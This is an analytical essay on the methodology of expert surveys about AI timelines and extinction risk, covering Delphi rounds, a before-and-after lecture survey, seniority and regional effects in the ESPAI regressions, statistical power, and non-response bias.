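The Delphi method replaces open debate with repeated anonymous questionnaires. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-round Delphi study from late 2025 in which 272 AI experts rated 24 risks and gave reasons. They could then see their peers' responses and revise their ratings. Anonymity is meant to keep people from deferring to whoever has the most status, and the written reasons help reveal disagreements that arise only because people read a definition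 differently.

The difference between rounds was therefore the information each expert had. The headline results don't show how much this changed anyone's forecasts, because they are averages for the whole panel and include no first-round figures for comparison. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody takes extra measures against them. Dangerous AI capabilities had the highest figure, 21.5%. AI experts in the XPT gave a lower chance of catastrophe from AI, even over a longer period (12% by 2100), but the XPT defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In the Delphi study, a financial loss of more than $100 billion was enough.

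Even a clear shift in forecasts between rounds would be hard to interpret. Experts might revise because a colleague's argument convinced them, because they realized they had misread a definition, or because they noticed that their forecasts were far from the average.

Repeated rounds also can't fix a question that doesn't fit its answer scale. One of the 24 risks concerned the welfare of AI systems, but the scale covered only harm to people, institutions and the like. Experts were told to adapt the part of the scale about human and civil rights. Many found this difficult, and several wrote that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the question more than a judgment of importance. Saeri and colleagues left this risk out of their main chart.

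### An hour in a lecture hall

The audience survey at Harvard in March 2026 is a weaker test, but the same people answered the same question before and after the event. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes about why he expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience had 13 minutes for questions. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys.

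The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but the average rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 respondents, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* breaks these results down by how much people had already heard about the subject.

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in points |
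|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The self-described experts' average fell because two people changed their answers. The trend across the other three groups is stronger evidence. It can't be explained by newcomers starting with lower estimates, because familiarity did not correlate significantly with estimates before the event.

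*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts only once, and found that those least familiar with safety arguments were also the least concerned. Arguments may have made the other experts more worried, or worried people may have sought out the arguments, and a single survey can't show which happened. The Harvard audience answered twice, before and after a talk, but there was no comparison group that answered twice without hearing it. People may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who is one of the study's two authors. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers in any field.

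### Changing one thing at a time

None of these studies varied only one kind of depth.

| Case | Time spent | Arguments heard | Others' forecasts | Question in parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT | Dozens of hours, over many subjects | Yes | Yes | No fixed method |
| Adversarial collaboration | Medians of 80 and 31 hours | Yes | Yes | Yes, through cruxes |
| Delphi study | Three rounds | Yes, in writing | Yes | Same 24 risks throughout |
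| Harvard event | About an hour | Yes, mostly from one speaker | Not by design | No |

The XPT comes closest to separating them because its stages added new teammates and new forecasts one step at a time. But everyone went through the stages in the same order, so the effect of seeing other teams' forecasts at the end is mixed with the effects of four months of news and fatigue.

A survey after the XPT gives a glimpse of what happens when people forecast one part of the problem. Participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 1%, compared with 0.225% for the same people without the assumption. For the AI experts, the figures were 6% and 2%. A coherent forecaster's overall risk must be at least

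P(AGI by 2070) × P(extinction | AGI by 2070).

If the superforecasters gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2070, this comes to 0.5%, more than twice their direct answer. For the experts it comes to 3%, against a direct answer of 2%. An even chance seems a modest assumption, since both groups had dated advanced AI before 2070. The forecasts may nonetheless be consistent, because the survey's AGI had to be a cheap and full substitute for human labor or transform the economy as much, which may be harder to achieve than the advanced AI they had dated. Also, a rule of probability that applies to each person's forecasts need not hold for the group's medians. Still, forecasting in parts may well have raised both groups' estimates.

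Cleaner experiments exist on general forecasting, where the answers become known. Karger and his colleagues divided 1,500 members of the public into three groups and gave them short-run questions. One group got no reward for accuracy, another was paid for accuracy, and the third was paid for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the unpaid group. The payment may have led people to take more care, but the experiment didn't isolate the effect of time.

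The XPT recruitment notice also promised a training module that had improved forecasting accuracy in a randomized trial. That trial tested the effect of teaching people how to forecast, not of hearing arguments about AI.

Evidence on teams comes from the Good Judgment Project, the tournament series that identified the first superforecasters. According to *Research summary prediction polling*, teams of the most accurate 2% of forecasters did better than their members' individual records predicted. They also wrote more explanations and comments, and longer ones, so extra effort may explain some of their advantage. Karger said nobody yet knows whether thinking hard about rare events gives better answers than an off-the-cuff guess.

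For a later study of nuclear risk, his team decided to survey about 100 experts instead of keeping them in discussion for four months, because in the XPT first forecasts had barely changed and many experts had dropped out. This is sensible for people who already have a considered view, and the XPT had recruited people who had studied existential risk. It is less clearly right for machine learning researchers who first think about full automation while filling in a web form, because at Harvard the people who knew least about the subject changed their views the most.

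## Seniority and field of research

Seniority might affect forecasts because a professor who started in the 1990s has seen several approaches to AI come and go, while a second-year PhD student may have known only the recent boom. If it does, a survey's result depends on the mix of career stages among its respondents. The mix of roboticists and machine learning researchers, or of academics and company researchers, could matter in the same way. The main surveys have found no reliable link between seniority and forecasts of HLMI, but their tests were small. Forecasts differ much more clearly by the region where researchers took their first degree.

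### Four groups of experts

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives separate results for four groups surveyed in 2012 and 2013. The groups were people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees at two conferences on AGI, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most cited living authors in AI according to Microsoft Academic Search. The table gives the median years by which each group expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, under the paper's looser definition.

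| Group | Replies | Response rate | 10% | 50% | 90% | Mean year for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 2092 |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 2073 |
| Greek AI researchers | 26 of 250 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 2097 |
| Most cited authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 2072 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 2081 |

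The most cited authors' median for the 50% point is ten years later than that of the AGI conference attendees. Seniority could explain the gap, but so could other differences between the groups. Müller and Bostrom describe the most cited authors as senior, older than the average academic, and often from the US. The AGI attendees had chosen conferences whose participants believe the field should return to pursuing general intelligence directly. They also knew the surveyors, who had organized or hosted the conferences.

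Comparing the most cited authors with the Greek researchers comes closest to testing the effect of seniority, since both groups work mainly on technical AI and most of them probably didn't know the surveyors. Both groups' median year for a 50% chance is 2050, although the Greek researchers gave an earlier year for a 10% chance and a much later one for 90%. However, only 26 Greek researchers replied, all from one professional association, and some may have been quite senior.

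The ten-year gap between the most cited authors and the AGI attendees also depends on using medians, since their mean years are 2072 and 2073. The means are unreliable, though, because respondents could enter any year up to 5000. Among the 29 most cited authors, the standard deviation was 110 years, which gives their mean a standard error of about 20 years.

The overall median of 2040 is the same as the median for attendees of a conference on AGI, who supplied 42% of the replies. Treating 2040 as the view of AI experts in general therefore gives these attendees a lot of weight. Anyone who belonged to two groups answered once but counted in both.

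### Citations and career length in the 2016 ESPAI

The 2016 ESPAI allows a better test, because all respondents came from the same two conferences and the analysts could adjust for other differences. In February 2017, about eight months after the survey closed, the team looked up respondents on academic websites, LinkedIn and Google Scholar. They recorded each person's citation count and years since starting a PhD.

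Grace and colleagues then fitted a regression, which estimates how each trait relates to the forecast when the others stay the same:

log T = a + b₁ · log(citations) + b₂ · (years since starting a PhD) + framing + gender + region + error.

T is the number of years within which the respondent gives HLMI a 50% chance of arriving. Using the log of citations keeps a few very highly cited people from dominating the result. Respondents averaged 2,740 citations, but the average of their logs corresponds to about 365 citations. The team used a robust regression, which gives less weight to extreme answers.

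Because the model predicts the log of the wait, a coefficient b multiplies the wait by e^b. The team standardized the inputs, so the coefficients for citations and career length show the effect of one standard deviation. The last column below converts the coefficients to percentages.

| Trait | Coefficient | Standard error | p | Wait for HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More citations | −0.10 | 0.13 | .45 | 10% shorter |
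| More years since starting a PhD | 0.10 | 0.13 | .47 | 10% longer |
| Fixed-probabilities framing | −0.34 | 0.17 | .044 | 29% shorter |
| First degree in Europe, compared with Asia | 0.52 | 0.22 | .016 | 68% longer |
| First degree in North America, compared with Asia | 1.05 | 0.21 | < .001 | 186% longer |

Neither measure of seniority had a significant effect, and the two estimates have opposite signs. They may be compatible, because with both measures in the model, the citation coefficient compares people at the same career stage and so reflects prominence more than experience. For someone one standard deviation above average on both measures, the estimated effects cancel almost exactly.

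The regional difference is far larger. Respondents with a first degree from Asia gave a combined forecast of a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those with a first degree from North America. The figures were 28 years for China and 76 years for the US, the two countries with the most respondents.

Asian respondents also gave earlier dates than North Americans for every job in the survey, but the size of the gap varied a lot.

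| Years until a 50% chance of automation | Asia | Europe | North America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10.2 | 13.2 | 10.6 |
| Retail salesperson | 10.0 | 18.8 | 20.2 |
| Surgeon | 31.4 | 46.4 | 41.0 |
| AI researcher | 109.0 | 80.0 | 123.6 |
| All occupations (FAOL) | 104.2 | 130.8 | 168.6 |

Asians and North Americans almost agreed about truck drivers, and Europeans gave the earliest date for AI researchers, so general regional optimism about AI doesn't explain these figures well. But few people were asked the FAOL questions (97 gave an FAOL forecast in 2016), so some of the irregularities could be noise.

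The survey doesn't show what causes the regional gap. The team used the location of each respondent's undergraduate institution as a proxy for country of origin. Many of the Asian respondents were studying or working outside Asia, so the gap can't simply reflect where people work now. The proxy also puts some people in the wrong region, which would tend to make the measured gap smaller than the real one.

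The regional gap makes the comparison in Müller and Bostrom even harder to interpret. If Americans were already giving later dates in 2013, the many Americans among the most cited authors could have made that group's median later without any effect of seniority.

### The 2019 survey

Zhang and colleagues ran similar regressions in *Forecasting AI Progress*, using forecasts from 289 researchers. The researchers forecast human-level machine intelligence, when machines can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The regressions included citations, whether the researcher worked in academia, and years since the undergraduate degree as a stand-in for age.

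None of these three had a significant effect. In the full model, researchers with more citations gave slightly later dates and those further from their first degree gave slightly earlier ones, the reverse of the 2016 results. The two surveys measured career length differently, but one would expect a reversal like this if the true effects are close to zero or too small for the samples to detect.

Researchers with a first degree from Asia again gave earlier dates than those with one from North America. The paper reports that their timelines were 49% shorter, but this seems to treat a log coefficient as a percentage. The coefficient is −0.47 in the model with only demographic traits and −0.50 in the full model. These convert to timelines that are 38% and 39% shorter. The same correction changes the paper's 57% for the fixed-probabilities framing to 43%.

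According to the paper's text, only framing had a significant effect in the full model, but the table also marks the difference between Asia and North America as significant. *Forecasting AI Progress* states that none of its significant results would remain significant after a Holm correction, which sets a stricter standard when researchers test many variables at once. The 2019 regional result is therefore weak evidence on its own, but it is more believable because the ESPAI found a significant difference in the same direction in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

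### Seniority in the 2023 ESPAI

AI Impacts' wiki page *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) addresses how seniority affects the results, but its figures cover how good or bad HLMI would be, not when it will arrive. They give the share of each group that assigned at least a 5% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes such as human extinction. Among all participants, the share was 57.8%.

| Measure | Lowest cut-off | Middle cut-off | Highest cut-off |
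|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 100 or more: 62.3% | 1,000 or more: 59.0% | 10,000 or more: 56.3% |
| Started PhD | By 2018: 58.8% | By 2013: 58.5% | By 2003: 54.7% |
| Years in current field | 5 or more: 54.4% | 10 or more: 51.4% | 20 or more: 48.0% |

AI Impacts concludes that seniority had little effect on these opinions, which fits the results for citations and PhD dates better than those for years in the field. The share among people with at least 20 years' experience was almost 10 percentage points below the overall share. The overall share includes this group, so the gap between it and the other respondents is larger. If about half of the respondents had been in their field for at least five years, the share among those with less experience would be about 61%, or 13 points above the most experienced group.

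The table doesn't give group sizes, so it is hard to tell how reliable this is. If the most experienced group had 100 people, the 48.0% would have a margin of error of about 10 points.

In the paper's appendix, Grace and colleagues divided respondents into quarters, once by time in the field and once by citation count, and plotted a curve of HLMI timing forecasts for each group. They report that neither measure had a significant effect but don't give each group's forecast dates. The comparison by time in the field included 208 people and the one by citations included 229, although 1,714 people had forecast HLMI.

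The samples were probably this small because the team had to look up the information by hand. It had collected public data on a random sample of 369 respondents to check who responds. About 62% of all respondents forecast HLMI, and 62% of 369 is 229, the number in the citation comparison.

Among the 1,609 people in the comparison by region, those with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else combined. The gap in 2016 was 44 years, but it was between Asia and North America alone, so we can't tell from these figures how much the gap has shrunk.

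A regional gap can also shift the overall forecast when the mix of respondents changes. Among respondents whose region was known, the share with a first degree from Asia rose from about a third in 2016 to 39% in 2023. Even if that group had expected HLMI 44 years earlier than everyone else, the rise would have brought the combined forecast forward by only about two and a half years, compared with the 14 years it actually moved.

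### Companies, universities and subfields

Industry and academic respondents to the 2023 ESPAI gave similar answers about how HLMI would turn out. The median respondent in each group put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 5%. For extremely good outcomes, the medians were 12.75% in industry and 10% in academia. The team also checked whether demographic traits were related to expected arrival dates, and singled out only region.

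In interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers at frontier companies saw a much clearer path to automating AI research than academics did. This seems to conflict with the survey results, but the interviews asked about a different milestone, and "industry" in the ESPAI covers any company whose staff publish at the main conferences, including many that don't build frontier models. In the 2019 regression, academics predicted waits about 19% longer than other researchers did, but the 95% confidence interval ranged from 16% shorter to 69% longer, so there could be a difference between sectors that these surveys didn't detect.

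The surveys don't break down HLMI forecasts by subfields such as computer vision or robotics, so the evidence on field of research is indirect. In 2023, the ESPAI expanded to four more publication venues, which brought in authors from a wider range of specialties. Grace and colleagues compared authors from the two original conferences with the rest. The two groups' 50% dates differed by a quarter of a year for HLMI and by about six years for FAOL. For the narrow tasks, the difference was less than 0.6 years, except for playing every Atari game (4.5 years) and telephone banking (1.3 years).

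Publication venue is only a rough guide to a researcher's specialty. More than 500 of the people who opened the survey had published at both an old and a new venue, and vision and robotics researchers may well submit to the same conference.

In 2017, AI researcher Toby Walsh asked a wider range of people an almost identical HLMI question. The median date was 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists. Grace and colleagues give 2057 for their own machine learning researchers and consider these differences tiny compared with the regional gap. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the philosophers and theorists also gave 50% dates within two years of those given by the most cited authors, although many of them were critical of claims that AI progress would be easy.

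These comparisons suggest that field of research matters less than region for forecasts of HLMI. Field could matter more for narrower milestones, because specialists may know about obstacles in their own area that others don't.

### Why measures of seniority disagree

In the 2023 figures, participants with at least five years in their field were less worried than average about extremely bad outcomes, while those with at least 100 citations were more worried. Some of this difference may be due to chance, but the two measures also select different people.

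A simple model shows how citation measures depend on career length and subfield. Suppose a researcher publishes p papers a year and each paper gains c citations a year. After t years, her total number of citations is

C = p · c · t² / 2.

For an h-index of h, she needs h papers with at least h citations each. A paper needs h/c years to collect h citations, so she must have written h papers by year t − h/c. This gives

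h = p · c · t / (p + c).

A researcher who publishes three papers a year, each cited four times a year, has an h-index of about 9 after five years and 34 after twenty, even though she has become no more productive or influential per year. Gates's finding about h-indexes and the risk arguments could therefore partly reflect age.

Suppose her colleague publishes as many papers as she does, but in a smaller subfield where each paper gains only two citations a year. After twenty years, his h-index is 24. He needs about 18 years to reach 1,000 citations, while she needs about 13. A cut-off at 1,000 citations would therefore select people at different career stages in different subfields.

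Job titles are even harder to compare. A lecturer in the UK usually has a research post similar to that of an assistant professor in the US, where a lecturer often only teaches. Companies use titles such as "research scientist" for people at very different career stages. An interview study that counts professors and directors as senior may leave out equally experienced company researchers.

Years since starting a PhD has a similar meaning across countries and subfields. But by this measure, someone who moved into AI last year after two decades in physics counts as senior, and people who never started a PhD can't be classified. Years in the current field is more accurate for the physicist, but it doesn't distinguish a long career without notable results from a distinguished one. A survey team has to decide whether to measure age, experience in AI or prominence, since each could affect forecasts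 differently.

### How large a difference the surveys could detect

The lack of a significant effect could mean that senior and junior researchers agree, or that the sample was too small to show a difference. In the 2016 regression, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of career length runs from a 15% shorter forecast to a 42% longer one per standard deviation. Applied to the 2016 forecast of 45 years, this gives a range of 38 to 64 years. An effect as large as the regional one is very unlikely, but a difference of ten years would be consistent with the data.

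A power calculation shows how large a difference must be for a survey to have a good chance of detecting it. With two groups of n₁ and n₂ people, the smallest difference in average log waits that a test has an 80% chance of finding significant at the 5% level is about

d = 2.8 × σ × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂),

where σ is the standard deviation of the log waits. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% significance level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance of detection.

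The 2016 results give a rough value for σ. Respondents were randomly split in half between the two question framings, so the standard error of the framing effect should be close to 2σ/√n. With a standard error of 0.168 and 259 HLMI responses, σ is about 1.35. The table uses this value for comparisons in the 2023 survey. It also converts d into a percentage, and into years for a group whose colleagues expect to wait 24 years.

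| Comparison in 2023 | Group sizes | Smallest detectable difference | Wait compared with 24 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most and least experienced quarters | 59 and 65 | 97% longer | 47 years |
| More and less experienced halves | 104 and 104 | 69% longer | 41 years |
| First degree in North America and in Asia | 414 and 624 | 27% longer | 31 years |
| Two halves of everyone who forecast HLMI | 857 and 857 | 20% longer | 29 years |

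These figures are approximate, because they assume that forecasts varied as much in 2023 as in 2016, and because a regression using each person's exact number of years would be somewhat more sensitive than a comparison of two halves. Still, the survey would have had a good chance of detecting a difference only if the most experienced quarter expected a wait almost twice as long as the least experienced quarter did.

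In the 2023 survey, Asian respondents' forecasts were 11 years shorter than everyone else's. With a combined forecast of 24 years, that gap implies roughly 17 years for Asian respondents and 28 for everyone else. If seniority had an equally large effect, comparing the more and less experienced halves of respondents would miss it about a quarter of the time, and comparing the most and least experienced quarters would miss it almost half the time. The survey could therefore easily have found a regional effect and no seniority effect even if the two were equally strong.

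AI Impacts could improve the test considerably by asking every respondent when they started their PhD, instead of looking it up for a sample. With all 1,714 HLMI forecasts, the test could detect a difference of about 20%, or five years on a 24-year wait. Detecting a 10% difference would require more than 3,000 people in each group, which in total is over twice as many as have ever answered the survey in one round.

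## Whether the topic decides who answers

About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not answer its survey. If the survey's topic influenced who answered, the results partly measure interest in the topic. This is a form of topic sensitivity, the degree to which people's answers, or their decision to answer, depend on the topic and their involvement with it.

Most critics suspect that researchers who worry about AI answer more often, which would push up estimates of extinction risk. Sarma and colleagues raise the opposite concern, that surveys may contain too many people optimistic about the field's potential. That could make the forecast dates for HLMI too early. They cite AI Impacts, whose argument was about who becomes an AI researcher in the first place. Comparing respondents with non-respondents can't detect that bias, because both groups chose the field.

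### The critics' case

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported objections to the survey soon after the 2023 results came out. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He said many came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some told respondents to assume that HLMI will be built, which not every researcher accepts, and he thought almost any answer to these could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risks carefully.

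Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He objected that it asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen, what the AI could do or when. He thinks such vague ideas distract people from more urgent existing problems.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation, as she generally does when strangers email asking her to do more work. She suspected that people who reply tend to get less email or be "keen to have their voices heard", and therefore tend to be more junior.

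Other critics pointed to AI Impacts' funding from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, both linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a threat to human survival. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, said that some people in AI were uncomfortable with the movement's focus on existential risk. Grace replied that at least one survey should measure whether most researchers share the movement's concern, and that she had written about the counterarguments herself. AI Impacts adds that funding for this work is easy to find, and that much of it goes to paying respondents in order to reduce non-response bias.

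Several of these objections are about the questions and would apply even if everyone had answered. But Dietterich declined to take part because of the survey's content. If many unworried researchers did the same, the results would overstate how worried the field is.

### What recipients knew

The 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. But the emails linked to earlier rounds and included some of the team's names and affiliations, so anyone who knew AI Impacts could guess that the survey would ask about risk.

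In 2022 Grace tested invitations with different logos, including those of the University of Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and some with none. All the combinations got response rates of 8–9% before reminders. She says this was not a careful experiment, because she also changed other parts of the invitation. The response rate also shows only how many people answered, so it would not have changed if a logo had attracted 50 worried researchers and put off 50 unworried ones.

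AI Impacts also paid respondents $50, or an equivalent reward, which gives people uninterested in the subject a reason to take part. It first ran a pilot with two groups of about 1,000 researchers and offered the money to only one. The paid group's response rate was so much higher that AI Impacts then offered the reward to everyone. If interest in AI risk drives participation, the unpaid respondents should have been more worried than the paid ones, so the pilot could also have tested for self-selection. But Grace and colleagues report only that payment raised the response rate. AI Impacts suggests a stronger test in future that would offer some people much more than $50.

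Of the 2,778 people who answered at least one question in the 2023 survey, 2,650 (95%) finished, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. AI Impacts calculated that the median probability of extinction would still be 5% even if the least worried 5% had dropped out and the least worried 5% of the rest had skipped the question. This is convincing for 2023, but only 73% of respondents finished in 2022, so dropouts could have affected that round much more.

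Another 492 people opened the 2023 survey and left without answering anything. They could see at most three pages of questions, and only the third mentioned extinction, so AI Impacts considers any bias from this group small. In the extreme case, where all 492 would have given extremely bad outcomes less than a 5% chance, the share giving at least 5% would fall from 58% to about 49%.

### Who answered and who didn't

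Grace and colleagues looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents.

| Group | Relative participation | How the group's answers differ | Effect of the group's low participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 66% | Less extreme outcomes, good or bad | Extreme outcomes look slightly likelier |
| First degree from Asia | 84% | Earlier HLMI, higher risk of extinction | HLMI looks later and extinction less likely |
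| At least 1,000 citations | 69% | Little difference found | Probably small |
| Industry | 61% | Same median for extinction | Probably small |

AI Impacts gives the figure for women as a percentage of the rate for everyone contacted, while the paper compares the share of women among respondents and non-respondents, as it also does for industry. The difference is too small to affect what follows.

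The biases from gender and region are small. About one in ten of the people contacted were women, and at 66% of the base response rate they would make up about 7% of respondents. Even if the average probability women gave to extinction were ten percentage points lower than men's, correcting their share would lower the overall average by about a third of a percentage point.

Researchers with a first degree from Asia made up 39% of those who forecast HLMI and whose region was known. If they responded at 84% of the base rate, they would be about 46% of the people contacted. They expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, so weighting their answers to match that share would move the combined date a little under a year earlier. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction was 10%, against 5% for Europeans and North Americans, so the same correction would raise the estimated risk,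 contrary to what the critics suspect.

Mitchell was right that prominent researchers answer less often. The surveys have found little difference between senior and junior researchers' forecasts, though their tests of timing were weak. A bigger limitation is that public records don't show how worried somebody is about AI, so the comparison can't directly test the critics' main suspicion, that this worry affects who answers.

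### Respondents who had barely thought about it

AI Impacts' strongest check uses a question about how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The five answers ranged from "very little" to "a great deal". On the form, "a little" meant that the subject had come up in conversation a few times, and "a great deal" meant that it had been a particular interest. Only 10.3% chose "a great deal".

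Among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the topic, the median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. The median was 9% among those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about it. So people with a strong interest in AI risk can't be the reason the overall median is as high as 5%. Looking only at the first group also leaves out most of those who would have recognized AI Impacts and guessed what the survey would ask.

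But the check can't show what the missing researchers think. Some may have followed the debate for years, rejected the idea of existential risk and ignored the invitation. A vague unease about AI might also have been enough to lead people who had barely thought about the subject to take a 16-minute survey about its future. And a median can hide differences, because so many people answer exactly 5%.

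Comparing the percentages of people who gave higher probabilities should reveal such differences, but the published figures conflict. One table in the paper reports the percentage of each group that gave each extreme outcome a probability above 10%.

| Outcome | Had thought little | Had thought a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 68% | 41% |
| Extremely bad | 34% | 71% |

Another table gives both groups a median of 5% for extremely bad outcomes, which is impossible if 71% of one group gave more than 10%. Most likely, the two figures in the last column are swapped. The shares for extremely bad outcomes would then be 34% and 41%, and combining the groups gives 38%, which matches the share of all respondents who gave at least 10%. With the figures as printed, only about 3% of the roughly 970 remaining respondents could have given such an answer. If the figures are swapped, interest in the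 subject goes with a modest difference in worry, rather than the enormous one implied by the printed figures.

There is no equivalent check for timing. AI Impacts asked respondents how much thought they had given to when HLMI will be developed, and 7.6% said "a great deal", but Grace and colleagues don't break down the timing forecasts by these answers. Anyone can do so with the anonymized data, preferably within each framing. If people who had barely thought about the question gave much later dates, that would suggest that self-selection makes the published dates too early.

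Of the 671 people asked, 44% thought their view on HLMI timing differed "not much" from the typical AI researcher's, and only 10% said "a lot". Respondents therefore don't see themselves as a fringe, but they could be wrong about what their colleagues think, especially if they mostly talk to those who agree with them.

### How far the missing 85% could move the result

If a proportion r of the people contacted respond, the average for everyone contacted differs from the respondents' average by

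(1 − r) × (non-respondents' average − respondents' average).

With a response rate of 15%, the average for everyone invited differs from respondents' average by 85% of the gap between respondents and non-respondents. The ESPAI's combined forecast averages people's curves, so a similar calculation works for HLMI. The table assumes that respondents' forecasts follow the steady-chance curve used earlier, with a 50% chance after 24 years, and that non-respondents' forecasts follow the same kind of curve but reach 50% after a different number of years.

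| Non-respondents' wait for a 50% chance | Wait for everyone contacted | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 15 years | 2038 |
| 24 years | 24 years | 2047 |
| 34 years | 32 years | 2055 |
| 48 years | 43 years | 2066 |

If the researchers who did not respond expected HLMI ten years later than the respondents did, the overall forecast would be eight years later. That is about half of the 17-year gap between the two question framings.

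The median probability for extremely bad outcomes is easier to shift. In 2023, 57.8% of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 5% chance. The median for everyone contacted would fall below 5% if the share among non-respondents were below 48.6%, about nine points lower than among respondents.

This would only take a response rate of 17% among the researchers who give at least 5% and 13% among the others. The response rates of women and of researchers in industry differed from their colleagues' by more than that. Nobody has shown that worry affects participation this much, but AI Impacts' checks can't rule it out.

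Self-selection would have to be far stronger to support the claim that hardly any researchers see a serious risk. If only 10% of everyone contacted would give extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, about 87% of that group would have had to answer, compared with 7% of everybody else, for the group to make up 57.8% of respondents. A vaguely worded email is very unlikely to have produced that difference. The survey is therefore good evidence that many researchers take the risk seriously, but much weaker evidence that the median is 5% rather than 2%.

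There is little evidence on how many people refuse to answer because of their opinions. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link where they could explain why they had declined, and 12 people used it. Two of them said they had declined partly to prevent consequences they expected from such research, namely that people would use the results to argue for slower AI development and that long-term risks would draw attention away from systemic problems. AI Impacts says this suggests that perhaps 10% of non-respondents refuse for such reasons, though it doubts the true figure is that high.

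If 10% of the 2023 non-respondents were unworried refusers and the rest were like the respondents, the median would stay at 5%. It would fall below 5% if unworried refusers made up more than about 16% of non-respondents. Two out of 12 is 17%, but with so few people the true share could easily be 5% or 40%. Someone can also object to how people will use a survey's results and still think the risk is substantial.

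### What a response rate shows

AI Impacts cites a 2003 analysis of 199 surveys to show that a 15% response rate is not unusual. The median rate in that analysis was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was around 10%. A reply under the forum post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* argues that the 15% rate doesn't seriously undermine the main conclusions. But similar rates in other surveys don't show that this survey's respondents are representative.

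AI Impacts also compares its work with a 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, which was 53% larger but had a response rate of 4%. It says that the survey doesn't appear to report any attempt to measure or reduce non-response bias, that its choice of whom to contact was not transparent, and that it apparently excluded 20% of completed questionnaires. AI Impacts has an interest in this comparison because it is defending its own work. It later excluded 23% of replies from its own 2024 round, though that was because it had invited those people by mistake.

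A low response rate matters mainly because it gives more weight to a few very interested people. If 3% of the researchers contacted care so much about a subject that they always answer, they would make up 20% of respondents at a 15% response rate and 75% at 4%. The lower rate adds little bias on its own. By the formula above, if respondents and non-respondents differed by the same amount in both surveys, the bias at 4% would be only 13% larger than at 15%.

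Portfolio describes a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, apparently the one by O'Donovan and colleagues, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open question. This doesn't prove that the ESPAI attracts worried researchers, because the two surveys also asked different questions. As Portfolio points out, someone can think extinction is a real possibility and still be more concerned about other problems.

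The ESPAI's response rate has fallen with each round, from 21% in 2016 to 17% in 2022, 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. The 2024 figure counts all 2,052 replies, not just the 1,580 that the team analyzed. Between 2023 and 2024, the median answer to the general extinction question rose from 5% to 10%. Part of this increase could reflect a change in who answered.

The doubling of the median also makes the change look larger than it was. Across the three extinction wordings, the share of respondents giving at least 10% rose from about 47% to 51%, just enough to raise the median to 10%. Even with no change in researchers' opinions, the same rise would have occurred if those who give at least 10% had become only about a sixth more likely to answer, relative to their colleagues.

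The commentator Richard Hanania gives the quartiles of a December 2024 survey, apparently this one, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* A quarter of respondents gave 1% or less, half gave 10% or less, and a quarter gave 25% or more. Suppose about 37% of the non-respondents would have answered 1% or less and the rest would have answered as the respondents did. With a 10% response rate, the median for everyone contacted would then be 1%.

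### Researchers who never got an invitation

AI Impacts invites only people who have recently published at its chosen venues. According to Portfolio, the team thinks researchers at frontier AI companies are probably underrepresented in the 2024 sample because these companies have been publishing less at those venues. A higher response rate wouldn't fix this, since people who don't publish there aren't invited. Industry researchers invited in 2023 were also less likely to respond.

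In the interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers at frontier companies saw a clearer path to automating AI research than academics did, so surveying more of them might make the combined forecast earlier, though probably not by much. Suppose these researchers were 5% of the field, the survey had missed all of them, and every one was certain that HLMI would arrive within a few years. With the same steady-chance curve as before, adding them would shorten the 2024 forecast's 18-year wait by just over one year.

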